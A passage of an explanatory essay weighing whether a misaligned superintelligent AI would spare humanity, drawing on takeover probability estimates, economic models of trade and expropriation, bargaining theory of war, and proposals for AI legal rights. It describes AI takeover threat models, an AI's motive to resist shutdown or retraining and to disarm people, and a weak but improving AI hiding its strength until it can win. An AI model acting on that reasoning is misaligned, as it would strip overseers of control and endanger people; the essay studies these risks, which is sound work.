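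Christiano has the stronger argument about how confident to be. One kind species is weak evidence that AI would be kind, but putting the probability near zero would require strong evidence against it, and Soares and Yudkowsky mostly offer reasons why kindness could go wrong. Those reasons count heavily against expecting a good life under such an AI, but less against expecting bare survival, since even an AI that liked people only as a collector likes live specimens would keep some of them alive.

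Greenblatt estimates the odds, assuming that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because somebody else, such as aliens they expect to meet, would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that impatience, a race or irrationality would stop a small motive from being enough. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives, for AI systems that want to harm people and for deaths during the takeover, he arrives at about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction and expects about half of all living people to die.

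Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A commenter on Redwood Research's post accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, while Greenblatt puts it at 85. So the forecast depends mostly on whether the AI would care even a little, which Christiano and Soares couldn't settle.

### Survival without control

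The same reader gives an example in which people survive but get nothing more. Suppose an AI counts each human death as −1, a star that humans use as they please as +10, and a star that it uses itself as +1,000. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to keep them alive. But it would never give people even one star to use as they pleased, because it would get 990 more points by using the star itself. Even if keeping people alive takes few resources, giving them a large share of the universe would leave the AI with much less.

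The valley's residents might keep their 400 megawatts but lose any say over when the dam opens its sluices. Wanting the residents alive gives an AI no reason to let them decide anything that matters to its plans, though they could still be free in their private lives. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes people in this position as pets at best, and another objects that being a pet is much better than being dead.

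Yudkowsky and Soares think confining humanity to a "terrarium" while an AI ruins all but a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Christiano thinks survival is much more likely than they do, but he says an AI takeover would probably be a serious and irreversible mistake even if it didn't kill billions of people. Greenblatt expects that people who survived a takeover would be disempowered, and that the future would probably be much worse as a result.

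An AI that cared slightly about people could also harm them. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worries that people who predict slightly kind AI systems rarely mention outcomes worse than death. An AI that cared about people in the wrong way would have a reason to keep them alive whether or not they wanted to live.

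## Would trading with people pay better than taking from them?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if they had something to sell. This hope usually rests on comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. So people might earn a living by trading with a superintelligence without being better than it at any task.

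### What comparative advantage promises

Yudkowsky explains the result with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. In Freedonia, ten hot dogs take 6 hours of labour and fifteen buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Both can make all their own, or Freedonia can bake 30 extra buns and swap them for 15 hot dogs from Sylvania.

| Country | Without trade | With trade |
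|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 18 hours for 30 hot dogs + 8 hours for 30 buns = 26 | 9 hours for 15 hot dogs + 16 hours for 60 buns = 25 |
| Sylvania | 30 hours for 30 hot dogs + 20 hours for 30 buns = 50 | 45 hours for 45 hot dogs = 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but trading still saves it an hour and saves Sylvania five. Both gain because a hot dog takes Freedonia as long to make as 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as 1.5. If they trade two buns for each hot dog, Freedonia gets hot dogs in less time by baking buns to trade, and Sylvania gets buns in less time by making hot dogs to trade.

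Neither column accounts for conquest. Suppose the hours are hours of oven time, and Freedonia's cooks could run Sylvania's ovens as fast as their own. Trading saves Freedonia one hour, while seizing the ovens would gain it fifty, almost enough to fill its own order twice.

The advantage of taking over trading grows as the stronger side gets more efficient. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the AI spends 10 joules to get a video that it would have used 20 joules to make. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules the person used, it could make 500 videos.

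The same essay claims that if the person made a hundred videos a day and the world lasted only one day, the AI would attempt a seizure even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. That figure seems too low, because an AI that tried and failed would lose the day's trade. The trade saves it 1,000 joules and a successful seizure would bring it a million, so it would need about one chance in a thousand to make the attempt worthwhile. Even so, the person would have very little protection. As the essay concludes, comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who are already safe from it, but it doesn't make them safe.

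Yudkowsky makes the objection with examples from history. Ricardo's law didn't keep horses out of glue factories once cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth as much as its hay. The law also didn't make it more profitable for Europeans to trade with Native Americans than to take their land, he writes, because "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

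*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with his conclusion but disputes his explanation. Ricardo compares trading with being left alone, so he assumes that both parties own themselves and can refuse to trade, which horses never could. Ricardo's model implies that Europeans could gain by trading peacefully and leaving people their land, but it doesn't rule out that they could gain even more by taking it. Europeans and Native Americans did trade, in furs and deerskins among other goods, but Europeans still took the land.

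The essay also describes a version of Ricardo's model in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. The dictator still wants each country to do the work it is relatively best at, so comparative advantage still determines who makes the wine, but not whether the Portuguese get anything for their work.

### When is a partner worth keeping?

Let *V* be what people's work is worth to the AI, *A* what it could get from the best other use of everything that sustains them, and *F* what it would lose by fighting them for it. Trading pays better than taking if

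*V* > *A* − *F*.

If people can't resist, *F* is close to zero, and the AI gains by keeping them only if they produce more than it could get by using their land, food and energy for something else.

*V* can be no higher than the price of the cheapest substitute. Yudkowsky compares selling goods to a superintelligence with trying to get $77 from Bernard Arnault for a biscuit. Arnault might enjoy the biscuit enormously, but he won't pay $77 if a shop sells the same one for less.

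Suppose the mechanics in the valley and their families use 10 megawatts, and machines that could do the same work would use 30. The AI saves 20 megawatts by keeping the mechanics. If it later designs machines that use only 5, it gains 5 megawatts by replacing them, even though they are as skilled as before. The mechanics may still have a comparative advantage in something, but the AI won't give them 10 megawatts for work it can get done with 5.

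The condition also applies to each resident separately, so needing mechanics gives the AI no reason to supply power to the rest of the valley.

A person whose food grows under lamps needs about 10 kilowatts, not counting housing or heating. If the AI has another use for that energy, trade is the better option only if the person's work is worth more to it than anything else it could do with 10 kilowatts.

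### Why people don't trade with ants

A common reply to hopes of trade is that humans don't trade with ants, which suggests that ants have nothing people want, or nothing people couldn't simply take. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this gets the reason wrong. Ants could sell services that people can't get by robbing them, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops, carrying glue into cracks or agreeing to stay out of the kitchen.

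Grace estimates that a million ants could be hired for $5 a day, since they eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar. A colony of meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. The colony could therefore keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. Grace concludes that people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would pay, but an AI could tell us these things.

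Some commenters think communication explains much less than this. People communicate fairly well with dogs and horses, and still own them rather than hire them. When a dog stars in a film, its trainer gets the fee. Another commenter doubts that a shared language would make ants employable, because they couldn't follow a plan that required any flexibility. Even if they agreed to leave a house, they might be back within a week. People might be similarly unable to follow what a superintelligence wanted from them.

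The most damaging reply gives four conditions for trading with ants. People must be able to talk to the ants with little effort, the ants must keep their promises, there must be jobs the ants can do reliably, and there must be no machine that could do those jobs with fewer resources. An AI and humanity might meet the first three conditions. But an AI that needed electricity still wouldn't pay people to pedal generators, however honest and diligent they were, because pedalling is a very inefficient way to generate it.

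Grace largely concedes this point. She expects people to eventually become less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. But she points out that an AI may become very powerful before it can do everything people do, so people could have niche uses for a while. That seems right, but their usefulness would protect them only while it lasted, and they would need some other protection afterward.

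### What would a purely selfish ruler do?

A more formal argument also builds on Grace's point that a thief can't steal work nobody has done yet. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks when a superintelligence would restrain itself even if it didn't care about people's welfare. The AI in his example wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He considers four cases, each meant to leave people in a weaker position than the last.

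In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI. The AI gets *E* from buying zinc, *S* from stealing it unpunished and −*P* from stealing it and being punished, where *S* > *E* > −*P*. People lose *H* if they tolerate the theft and *C* if they punish it. The AI buys its zinc when *C* is less than *H*, because people will punish theft, and steals it when *C* is greater, because they won't. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by an AI, as societies tolerate some crime.

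In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to neighbouring territory controlled by equally strong AI systems. The AI can now either take everything or skim, leaving people enough zinc that moving isn't worth the trouble. Taking everything brings it *S* once and then only *s* in each later period, because people have left. Skimming brings it *T* every period. Buying brings it *E*. Since *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*, the AI never buys anything.

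Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a unit of zinc next period is worth to the AI compared with a unit now. Skimming for ever is worth *T* / (1 − δ), and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ). The AI skims if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2. The AI gives up 4 now by skimming and gains 4 in every later period, so it skims if δ is at least one half.

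In the third case, there is a single ruler and people cannot flee. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a secure autocrat benefits when his subjects produce more. If the AI takes everything, people have no reason to make much zinc next year, so it taxes them instead if the same inequality as before holds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to choose taxation, because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that some researchers' plans to make AI safer by making it short-sighted could backfire, since a short-sighted ruler takes more.

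Thompson acknowledges that such a ruler could spare people but keep them as slaves, supplying food, medicine and schooling only as far as they raise output. Some colonies that depended on labour or tribute worked in much the same way.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take zinc, perhaps because many AI systems have insecure claims to it and none expects to hold it for long. The AI would take everything if people produced plenty, so they produce only what they need for themselves. The AI can steal that small amount for a payoff of *s*, ignore people and get *I* from doing something else, or pay in advance for zinc that people will make later. Thompson ranks the AI's payoffs *S* > *E* > *I* > *s*, where *S* is the payoff from stealing plenty and *E* is the payoff from a purchase. Waiting for the zinc reduces the value of the purchase to β*E*, so the AI pays in advance if β ≥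 *I* / *E*. If a purchase is worth 5 and ignoring people is worth 3, β has to be at least 0.6. A less patient AI, with a lower β, leaves people alone to live at subsistence.

This last result depends on a change in how robbery and trade are ranked. For the ruler in the third case, robbing people who have nearly stopped producing is still worth more than honest trade. In the credit case, Thompson assumes it is worth less, because stealing next to nothing wastes energy and attention the AI could use elsewhere. If the old ranking applied, the AI would take the subsistence zinc and people would have no bargaining power. The game also ends when people deliver, so it leaves out the risk that the AI takes back what it paid, which would be lowest if people had already eaten the payment.

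Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about future output. If so, power and indifference alone don't guarantee catastrophe. Rivalry between AI systems can help people by giving them somewhere to flee, but it can also hurt them by making an AI grab what it can before another does.

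### What if the AI doesn't need the people?

In all four cases, the AI gets its zinc from people and can't move them aside to do the mining itself. Thompson defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at mining, its processing power might be more valuable in interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to people.

That argument works if processing power is what limits the AI and stays scarce. But an AI that can build more processors, or simple mining machines that need very little processing, can pursue both zinc and the stars.

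To see how much depends on this, suppose the single ruler has one more option. In the first year it takes everything, which is worth 10, and spends 20 on machines. From the second year on, the machines use the people's land and energy to bring in 9 a year after running costs. The other numbers stay the same.

| δ | Take everything | Tax | Replace people with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | −4 |
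| 0.8 | 18 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 71 |

The parameter δ measures the AI's patience. An AI with a δ of 0.4 robs people, one with a δ of 0.8 taxes them, and one with a δ of 0.9 is patient enough to replace them. Patience is reassuring in Thompson's model because people are the only thing the AI can invest in. Once it can also invest in machines, a long-lived digital mind would wait for the returns.

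If the machines brought in less than the 6 a year that the AI gets from taxing people, replacing people would not be worthwhile, however patient the AI was. So Thompson's conclusion holds as long as human output is worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same resources, but he assumes this in his model rather than showing it.

He briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that if its industry harmed people, they might pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But if the AI has no use for anything they can offer, they can't pay it to stop, however desperate they are. It may also want their land, even if it doesn't want their zinc.

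Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models wages in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing needed to reproduce the same work, which is the same ceiling as in the example of Arnault's biscuit. If the computing that could replace you for a day would earn $400 elsewhere, your work is worth $400 a day, but if it would earn $4, your work is worth only $4.

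Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* suggests reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that it would be worth trading with ants. An AGI always has something else it could be doing, so some jobs may not be worth its time. Fortune (2026) reported an optimistic version of this argument, in which companies may never automate much of today's work because it isn't important enough for growth. People could then keep their jobs, but they might not earn enough to live on.

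Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income approaches zero. This would not necessarily make workers poorer, because their share would also shrink to almost nothing if the economy grew a thousandfold while wages stayed the same. Whether workers can live on their wages depends on how cheaply machines can do their work, and on what food, land and energy cost by then.

### Losing through the market

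Suppose no AI in the valley steals anything. The companies there use AI systems to run data centres, they obey the law, and they buy electricity at auction like everybody else. A household needs 10 kilowatt-hours a day to pump water, cook and keep food cold. Its one worker earns $4 a day, because a machine would do the same work for $4.

At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the household pays $1 a day for electricity and has $3 left. Then the companies find a way to earn 60 cents from each kilowatt-hour, and their bids push the price up to 50 cents. The household's electricity now costs $5 a day, more than the $4 it has, so it can no longer afford to run the pump. This happens even though its worker still has a job and both sides still gain from every hour of work, as comparative advantage predicts.

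The AI systems are now competing with the household for electricity, even if none of them is misaligned and each is doing exactly what its owner asked.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same thing could happen to a whole economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour about 60 per cent. People can buy what they want mainly because they are paid to work. If AI does the work, most of the money stops going to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers need. Meanwhile, AI-run businesses may outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Some things could still be very cheap, so people might have endless entertainment but be unable to afford heating.

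Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a country that looks wealthy. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise during early automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, years of rising pay wouldn't be evidence that workers were safe.

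A company might prefer to keep its human staff, but it has to compete with companies willing to replace theirs. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks imagines managers who at first check an AI's work carefully. To save money, they stop checking after months without an error. They give it broader goals, then a bank account, then the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to hand over this control lose business to less cautious competitors.

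Hendrycks thinks the same process would affect which AI systems spread. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second will tend to earn more and other companies will copy it. He expects the most successful systems to be selfish, in the sense that they spread at people's expense, even if nobody designs them that way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, gives the example of AI managers that lay off thousands of workers, perhaps without believing they have done anything wrong.

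One answer is that governments can set rules for every company at once. The valley's council could reserve 400 megawatts for households, and no business would lose out to a rival by respecting the rule. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments. They also think governments would have less reason to look after people. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which is partly why they built schools and extended the vote. A state that got its revenue from AI profits and its security from machines would need them much less.

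Thompson's argument about the selfish ruler has the same structure. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks the powerful look after people because they need what people produce. He expects a selfish AI to have that need, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments and markets will lose it. Restrepo's model gives little support to Thompson's view that human work will keep its value.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose influence. Progress might be interrupted, because families who can't run their water pumps would still have votes for a while and could use them to close the data centres. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is the graph of wages, since people who are getting richer may see no reason to stop AI progress until they have lost much of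 their power to do so.

Ownership matters at least as much as wages. A family with its own stream, field and firewood can turn down $4 a day and live as it did before. Ricardo's guarantee covers that family because it can refuse to trade. A family that rents its home and buys its food has no such alternative. But if that family owned one ten-thousandth of the dam, the price rise would make it rich. The dam produces 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so the family's share would bring in $1,200 a day before expenses at 50 cents per kilowatt-hour.

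Unlike the horses that cars replaced, people can own the land, power stations and companies that AI systems need, and could live well on the income even if their work were worth nothing. But a share in a power station is worth something only if a court will enforce it against a company that would rather not pay, and courts are part of a government that would no longer need the owner's work or taxes.

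## Would it see people as a threat?

Even an AI that wanted nothing people own or make might have a reason to act against them, because they could stop it. People could switch it off, retrain it to want something else, or build another AI that got in its way.

### What people could do to it

Suppose an AI on the plateau has its own power supply and the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as it can. If the valley's residents switch it off, it calculates no more digits. If they retrain it to forecast the weather, it keeps running, but the result is just as bad for its present goal. So it has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no fear of death. That reason lasts only as long as the goal does, so an AI whose only task ends on Friday has no such reason to stop somebody from switching it off on Saturday.

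*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why owners would want to do these things. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The law treats the system as property, so the owner may delete it. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the owner. An AI that expected this would have a reason to disable the owner's helpers too, who might include most of humanity.

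Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who could never damage a superintelligence themselves might build a second one that could. Human laboratories and chip factories would then threaten the first AI more than human weapons would.

All this gives an AI a reason to disarm people, and killing them is only one way to do that. It could also protect itself by hiding, moving out of reach or making a deal.

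### Why a deal should beat a war

Political scientists have long asked why states fight when they could make deals. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that both sides lose something by fighting, so whatever the outcome of a war, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. To explain a war, one therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that this view of war as a failure of bargaining has replaced an older view of states as seeking victory.

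Suppose the AI and the residents both want the dam, which is worth 1 in total. A war would cost each side 0.1, and the AI would win it with probability *p*. Fighting is then worth *p* − 0.1 to the AI and 1 − *p* − 0.1 to the residents. Both sides prefer a deal that gives the AI a share *x* if

*p* − 0.1 < *x* < *p* + 0.1.

If the AI has a one-in-five chance of winning, giving it any share between 0.1 and 0.3 is better for both sides than fighting. For a 1,000-megawatt dam, the AI's share would be between 100 and 300 megawatts. The range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from a war.

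A deal can still be very bad for one side. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the deals both sides would prefer to fighting give it between 80 and 100 per cent of the dam, so the residents keep at most a fifth. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a side able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will offer the other side only what that side could expect from fighting. The side making the offer therefore keeps everything saved by avoiding a war.

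Some disputes seem to leave no room for compromise, such as who has the final say over the dam's sluices. Fearon doubts that this often explains a war, because the two sides could take turns, draw lots or compensate whoever gives way. Powell argues that even when the two sides can't divide the prize, there is some arrangement they both prefer to fighting, but the difficulty is getting them to stick to it.

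Fearon concludes that rational leaders fail to reach such deals mainly because each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to lie about them, or because at least one side can't commit to keeping its word.

### Misjudging who would win

Suppose the residents believe the AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning, while the AI knows its chance is 50 per cent. The residents will offer a share of at most 0.3, and the AI won't accept less than 0.4, so there is no deal.

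The AI could tell the residents how strong it is, but a weak AI would make the same claim to get a better offer. Proving its strength might be self-defeating, because if the AI demonstrates how it would take over the dam's control system, the residents will fix the fault. For the same reason, the residents wouldn't want to show the AI a hidden off-switch. Powell explains that a generous offer from the uninformed side makes war less likely but gives away more than necessary if the other side is weak. The best offer usually carries some risk of war.

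In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that such mistakes are especially likely between people and AI systems. A multiple-choice test score doesn't show how likely an AI system is to win a war. There would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and AI systems can behave unexpectedly outside the conditions in which people tested them. Goldstein acknowledges that two sides can be equally unsure without disagreeing, but he expects people and AI systems to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also fears that people who think of AI systems as docile servants will assume humans are certain to win, and so see no need to bargain.

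Better tests and war games could help here. But in a later study of civil wars, which Powell cites, Fearon observes that the two sides usually understand each other's strength after a few years, yet many civil wars last much longer. Something besides ignorance must keep them from settling.

### When one side is getting stronger

Now suppose that everybody knows the odds. The dam is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war in either year settles who controls it from then on. Each side still loses 0.1 if they fight. The AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning this year, but it is improving fast and will have a 90 per cent chance next year.

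If the residents fight now, they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping the dam for both years, so they can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. The AI can expect 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3.

If the residents wait, they can get at most the whole dam this year, worth 1. Next year they could expect nothing from a war, so if the AI makes the final offer, it can leave them nothing, for a total of 1. If the residents make the final offer, they must give the AI 0.8 and can keep 0.2, for a total of 1.2. Either way, they do better by fighting now.

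Yet both sides would prefer a deal. If the residents took 0.8 of the dam each year and the AI took 0.2, the residents would get 1.6 over two years and the AI would get 0.4. The AI has good reason to promise this now, but next year it could get at least 0.8 by breaking the promise, and nobody could enforce it. Fearon therefore attributes preventive wars to a commitment problem rather than to the growth of one side's power in itself.

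How fast power shifts is crucial. Suppose that the AI makes the final offer and that only its chance of winning next year varies:

| AI's chance of winning next year | Most the residents can get by waiting | What they can expect by fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

If the AI's chance rises only to 0.3, it can keep the peace by giving the residents enough of the dam this year. If it rises above 0.4, even the whole dam isn't enough. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts of power lead to war in the same way in several kinds of conflict. Goldstein expects AI to cause such shifts, because more data and computing make systems more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may start improving themselves. He suggests limiting how fast their capabilities grow.

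The AI can make the same calculation. If it waits for the residents to attack, it can expect 0.3. If a surprise attack would raise its chance of winning this year to 30 per cent, it could expect 0.5, so it would strike first. But if the residents never realised how strong it was about to become, they would leave it alone, and it would get at least 0.8 next year even if it got nothing this year. An AI that is weak but improving may therefore have more reason to look harmless than to attack.

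The example may make war look more likely than it is, because it treats the residents as a single player. Real residents would disagree about whether the AI would improve that much, and some would be making money from it. They might not act until it was too late. An AI that expected them to hesitate would have less reason to strike first.

Some concessions change the balance of power by themselves. Fearon's example, as Goldstein recounts it, is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have an advantage in any later fight. Goldstein thinks an off-switch would be similar, because an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute with people. Letting an AI improve itself would instead give the AI a lasting advantage. Even a compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would make it somewhat stronger, and it could then ask for more.

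Goldstein also fears that a war between people and AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to protect. AI systems might have neither, and their data centres might be in human cities. Among other remedies, he suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to fight over and a place to stop fighting.

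### Could legal rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off and retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

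In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it.

People might instead promise never to delete the AI, while still making it work for them. With these payoffs, that could succeed: if people kept 3,500 of the 5,000 and gave the AI 1,500, the AI would do better by obeying than by fighting. But Salib and Goldstein show that the solution is fragile. Suppose attacking a passive opponent brings in only 3,999. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. If they did that, the AI would attack. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything it gives the AI comes out of people's share.

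Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should instead have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. A court could enforce a sale in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time, but it could not enforce a peace treaty after one side had destroyed the other. In their model, each side gains 3 from each sale. After 1,667 sales, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

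They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings are about relations between groups of people, whose relative strength was not about to change suddenly.

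The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more sales were needed, but if the sides are too impatient, no number of sales is enough. If each side values the next sale at δ times the present one, an endless series of sales is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. With one sale a day, a side would therefore have to value next year's gains at about 80 per cent of this year's or more, and with one a month, at more than 99 per cent.

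A second difficulty is that the model gives an attacker 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. The appendix to *AI Rights for Human Safety* has a shorter version in which each of three rounds of trade is worth 4 and an attack is worth 10, so peace beats attack by 12 to 10. But a side that traded twice, kept the 8 it had earned and attacked in the last round would have 18. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace requires a series of deals with no fixed end. But an AI that could tell when machines would replace its human suppliers would know roughly when the last worthwhile deal would come.

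Even when trade is worth more than war, each side has to trust the other. If a side expects a payoff of 5,001 from peace, it should attack as soon as it thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that the other side will. If it expects 10,000, it should keep the peace unless it thinks an attack is more than 83 per cent likely. This is why Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People would be giving up something they could easily have kept, which might convince later, stronger systems that the offer was sincere.

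### Would rights give AI systems too much power?

An AI that can own property can buy computers, weapons and political influence. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people pay it in computing power, which might be what it needs to become stronger. Rights that keep the peace at the dam this year could raise the AI's chance of winning to 90 per cent next year. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* recommends property and contract rights because they would provide a basis for better economic outcomes. But if AI systems owned much of the new wealth, faster growth could also shift power to them faster.

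Salib and Goldstein take the objection seriously, but reply that without rights, war with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain, so rights can at worst delay it. They would also attach duties to the rights. An AI would have to record how it used its computing power, and it couldn't invest in weapons or political influence, or improve itself without human supervision. It would have no right to copy itself and no general right to privacy. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt them.

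The first part of this reply holds only if the original game has the right payoffs, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible. If ordinary security measures could contain an AI, or if its training had left it content to be switched off, rights would strengthen a system that wasn't going to attack. Delay can also do harm if the AI uses the time to become unbeatable. The duties are a better answer, but they work only while people can detect and punish violations.

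Salib and Goldstein also play down the danger of granting rights too soon, arguing that people would probably unite to withdraw them if AI systems did something very frightening. That may reassure people, but it would give an AI reason to worry. It could lose its property because some other AI caused a scare, or because people broke their word when it suited them, as colonial governments did with many treaties.

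### How long would people remain a threat?

These models are about AI systems whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Goldstein says they don't apply to systems dramatically stronger than people, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein say that giving such systems rights would make no difference, because "We are dead either way." But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. It would need to be able to win at almost no risk, before people could destroy the things it wanted, and find nothing worth buying from people.

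An AI's fear of people gives it the strongest reason to attack them partway through its rise to power. An attack is hopeless while people can easily switch the AI off, and the AI has little to fear from them directly once they can no longer harm it.

But even a tiny remaining risk could matter to an AI with a great deal to lose. If people had a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking its plans, perhaps by building a rival AI, removing that risk would be worth a millionth of everything it hoped to achieve. That fraction is more than two thousand times the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. So an AI might be willing to leave people their sunlight but not the chip factories they could use to build a rival.

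Guarding against people for ever might also take more resources than a single war. Powell describes states that choose to fight because deterrence, year after year, would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. If guarding the dam against the residents takes 1% of its value every year, and a war that the AI is sure to win takes 10% once, guarding will have taken as much as the war after ten years and will take more from then on.

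A much stronger AI would find it easier both to fight people and to guard against them. It could watch every laboratory and control the supply of chips, and might then have no reason to kill anyone. The residents might keep their homes and their 400 megawatts, but an AI that feared a rival would never let them build their own data centre.

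## Who compares advanced AI with colonial conquest, and to show what?

People who warn about AI often bring up Columbus, Cortés or Pizarro, and they do so to make at least four different claims:

- The capability claim is that the side that looks weaker can win.
- The motive claim is that the stronger side wants something the weaker side has.
- The outcome claim is that contact ends badly for the weaker side.
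- The foresight claim is that the weaker side can't tell what is coming.

It's easy to run these together, because the conquest of Mexico seems to illustrate all four.

### Contact ends badly

The physicist Stephen Hawking made the best-known comparison with Columbus, though he was talking about aliens, not AI. In a television documentary in April 2010, he said that if aliens visited us, "the outcome would be much as when Columbus landed in America", which, he added, hadn't turned out well for the Native Americans (Heussner, *Stephen Hawking*, ABC News, 2010). He made the same comparison in a 2016 documentary, according to National Geographic's *Stephen Hawking* (2018).

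That claim is about the outcome, but Hawking also suggested a motive in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010). He imagined aliens in massive ships who had used up everything on their home planet and wandered in search of others to conquer and colonise. The motive in the resource argument is slightly different, since Omohundro's AI would want more resources however much it had, while Hawking's aliens come because they have run out.

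In a 2014 article in The Independent, Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek compared AI with aliens. They wrote that if a superior civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, we probably wouldn't just tell it to call when it got here and promise to leave the lights on. Yet they thought the world was preparing for AI in more or less that way.

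The 2010 remark, which compares an alien arrival to Columbus's, is about how the visitors behave. The 2014 story, which compares AI to an alien arrival, is about complacency, and its point holds even if nobody knows whether the visitors intend conquest. Nor is the story about foresight, since the aliens have announced themselves. Because the two comparisons rest on different features, they can't be combined to show that AI is like Columbus. In *Intelligent Machines*, the astrophysicist Livio (2015) set Hawking's warning about aliens beside his 2014 warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Livio remarked that the two, if taken seriously, might imply that people should neither look for aliens nor try to build superior machines.

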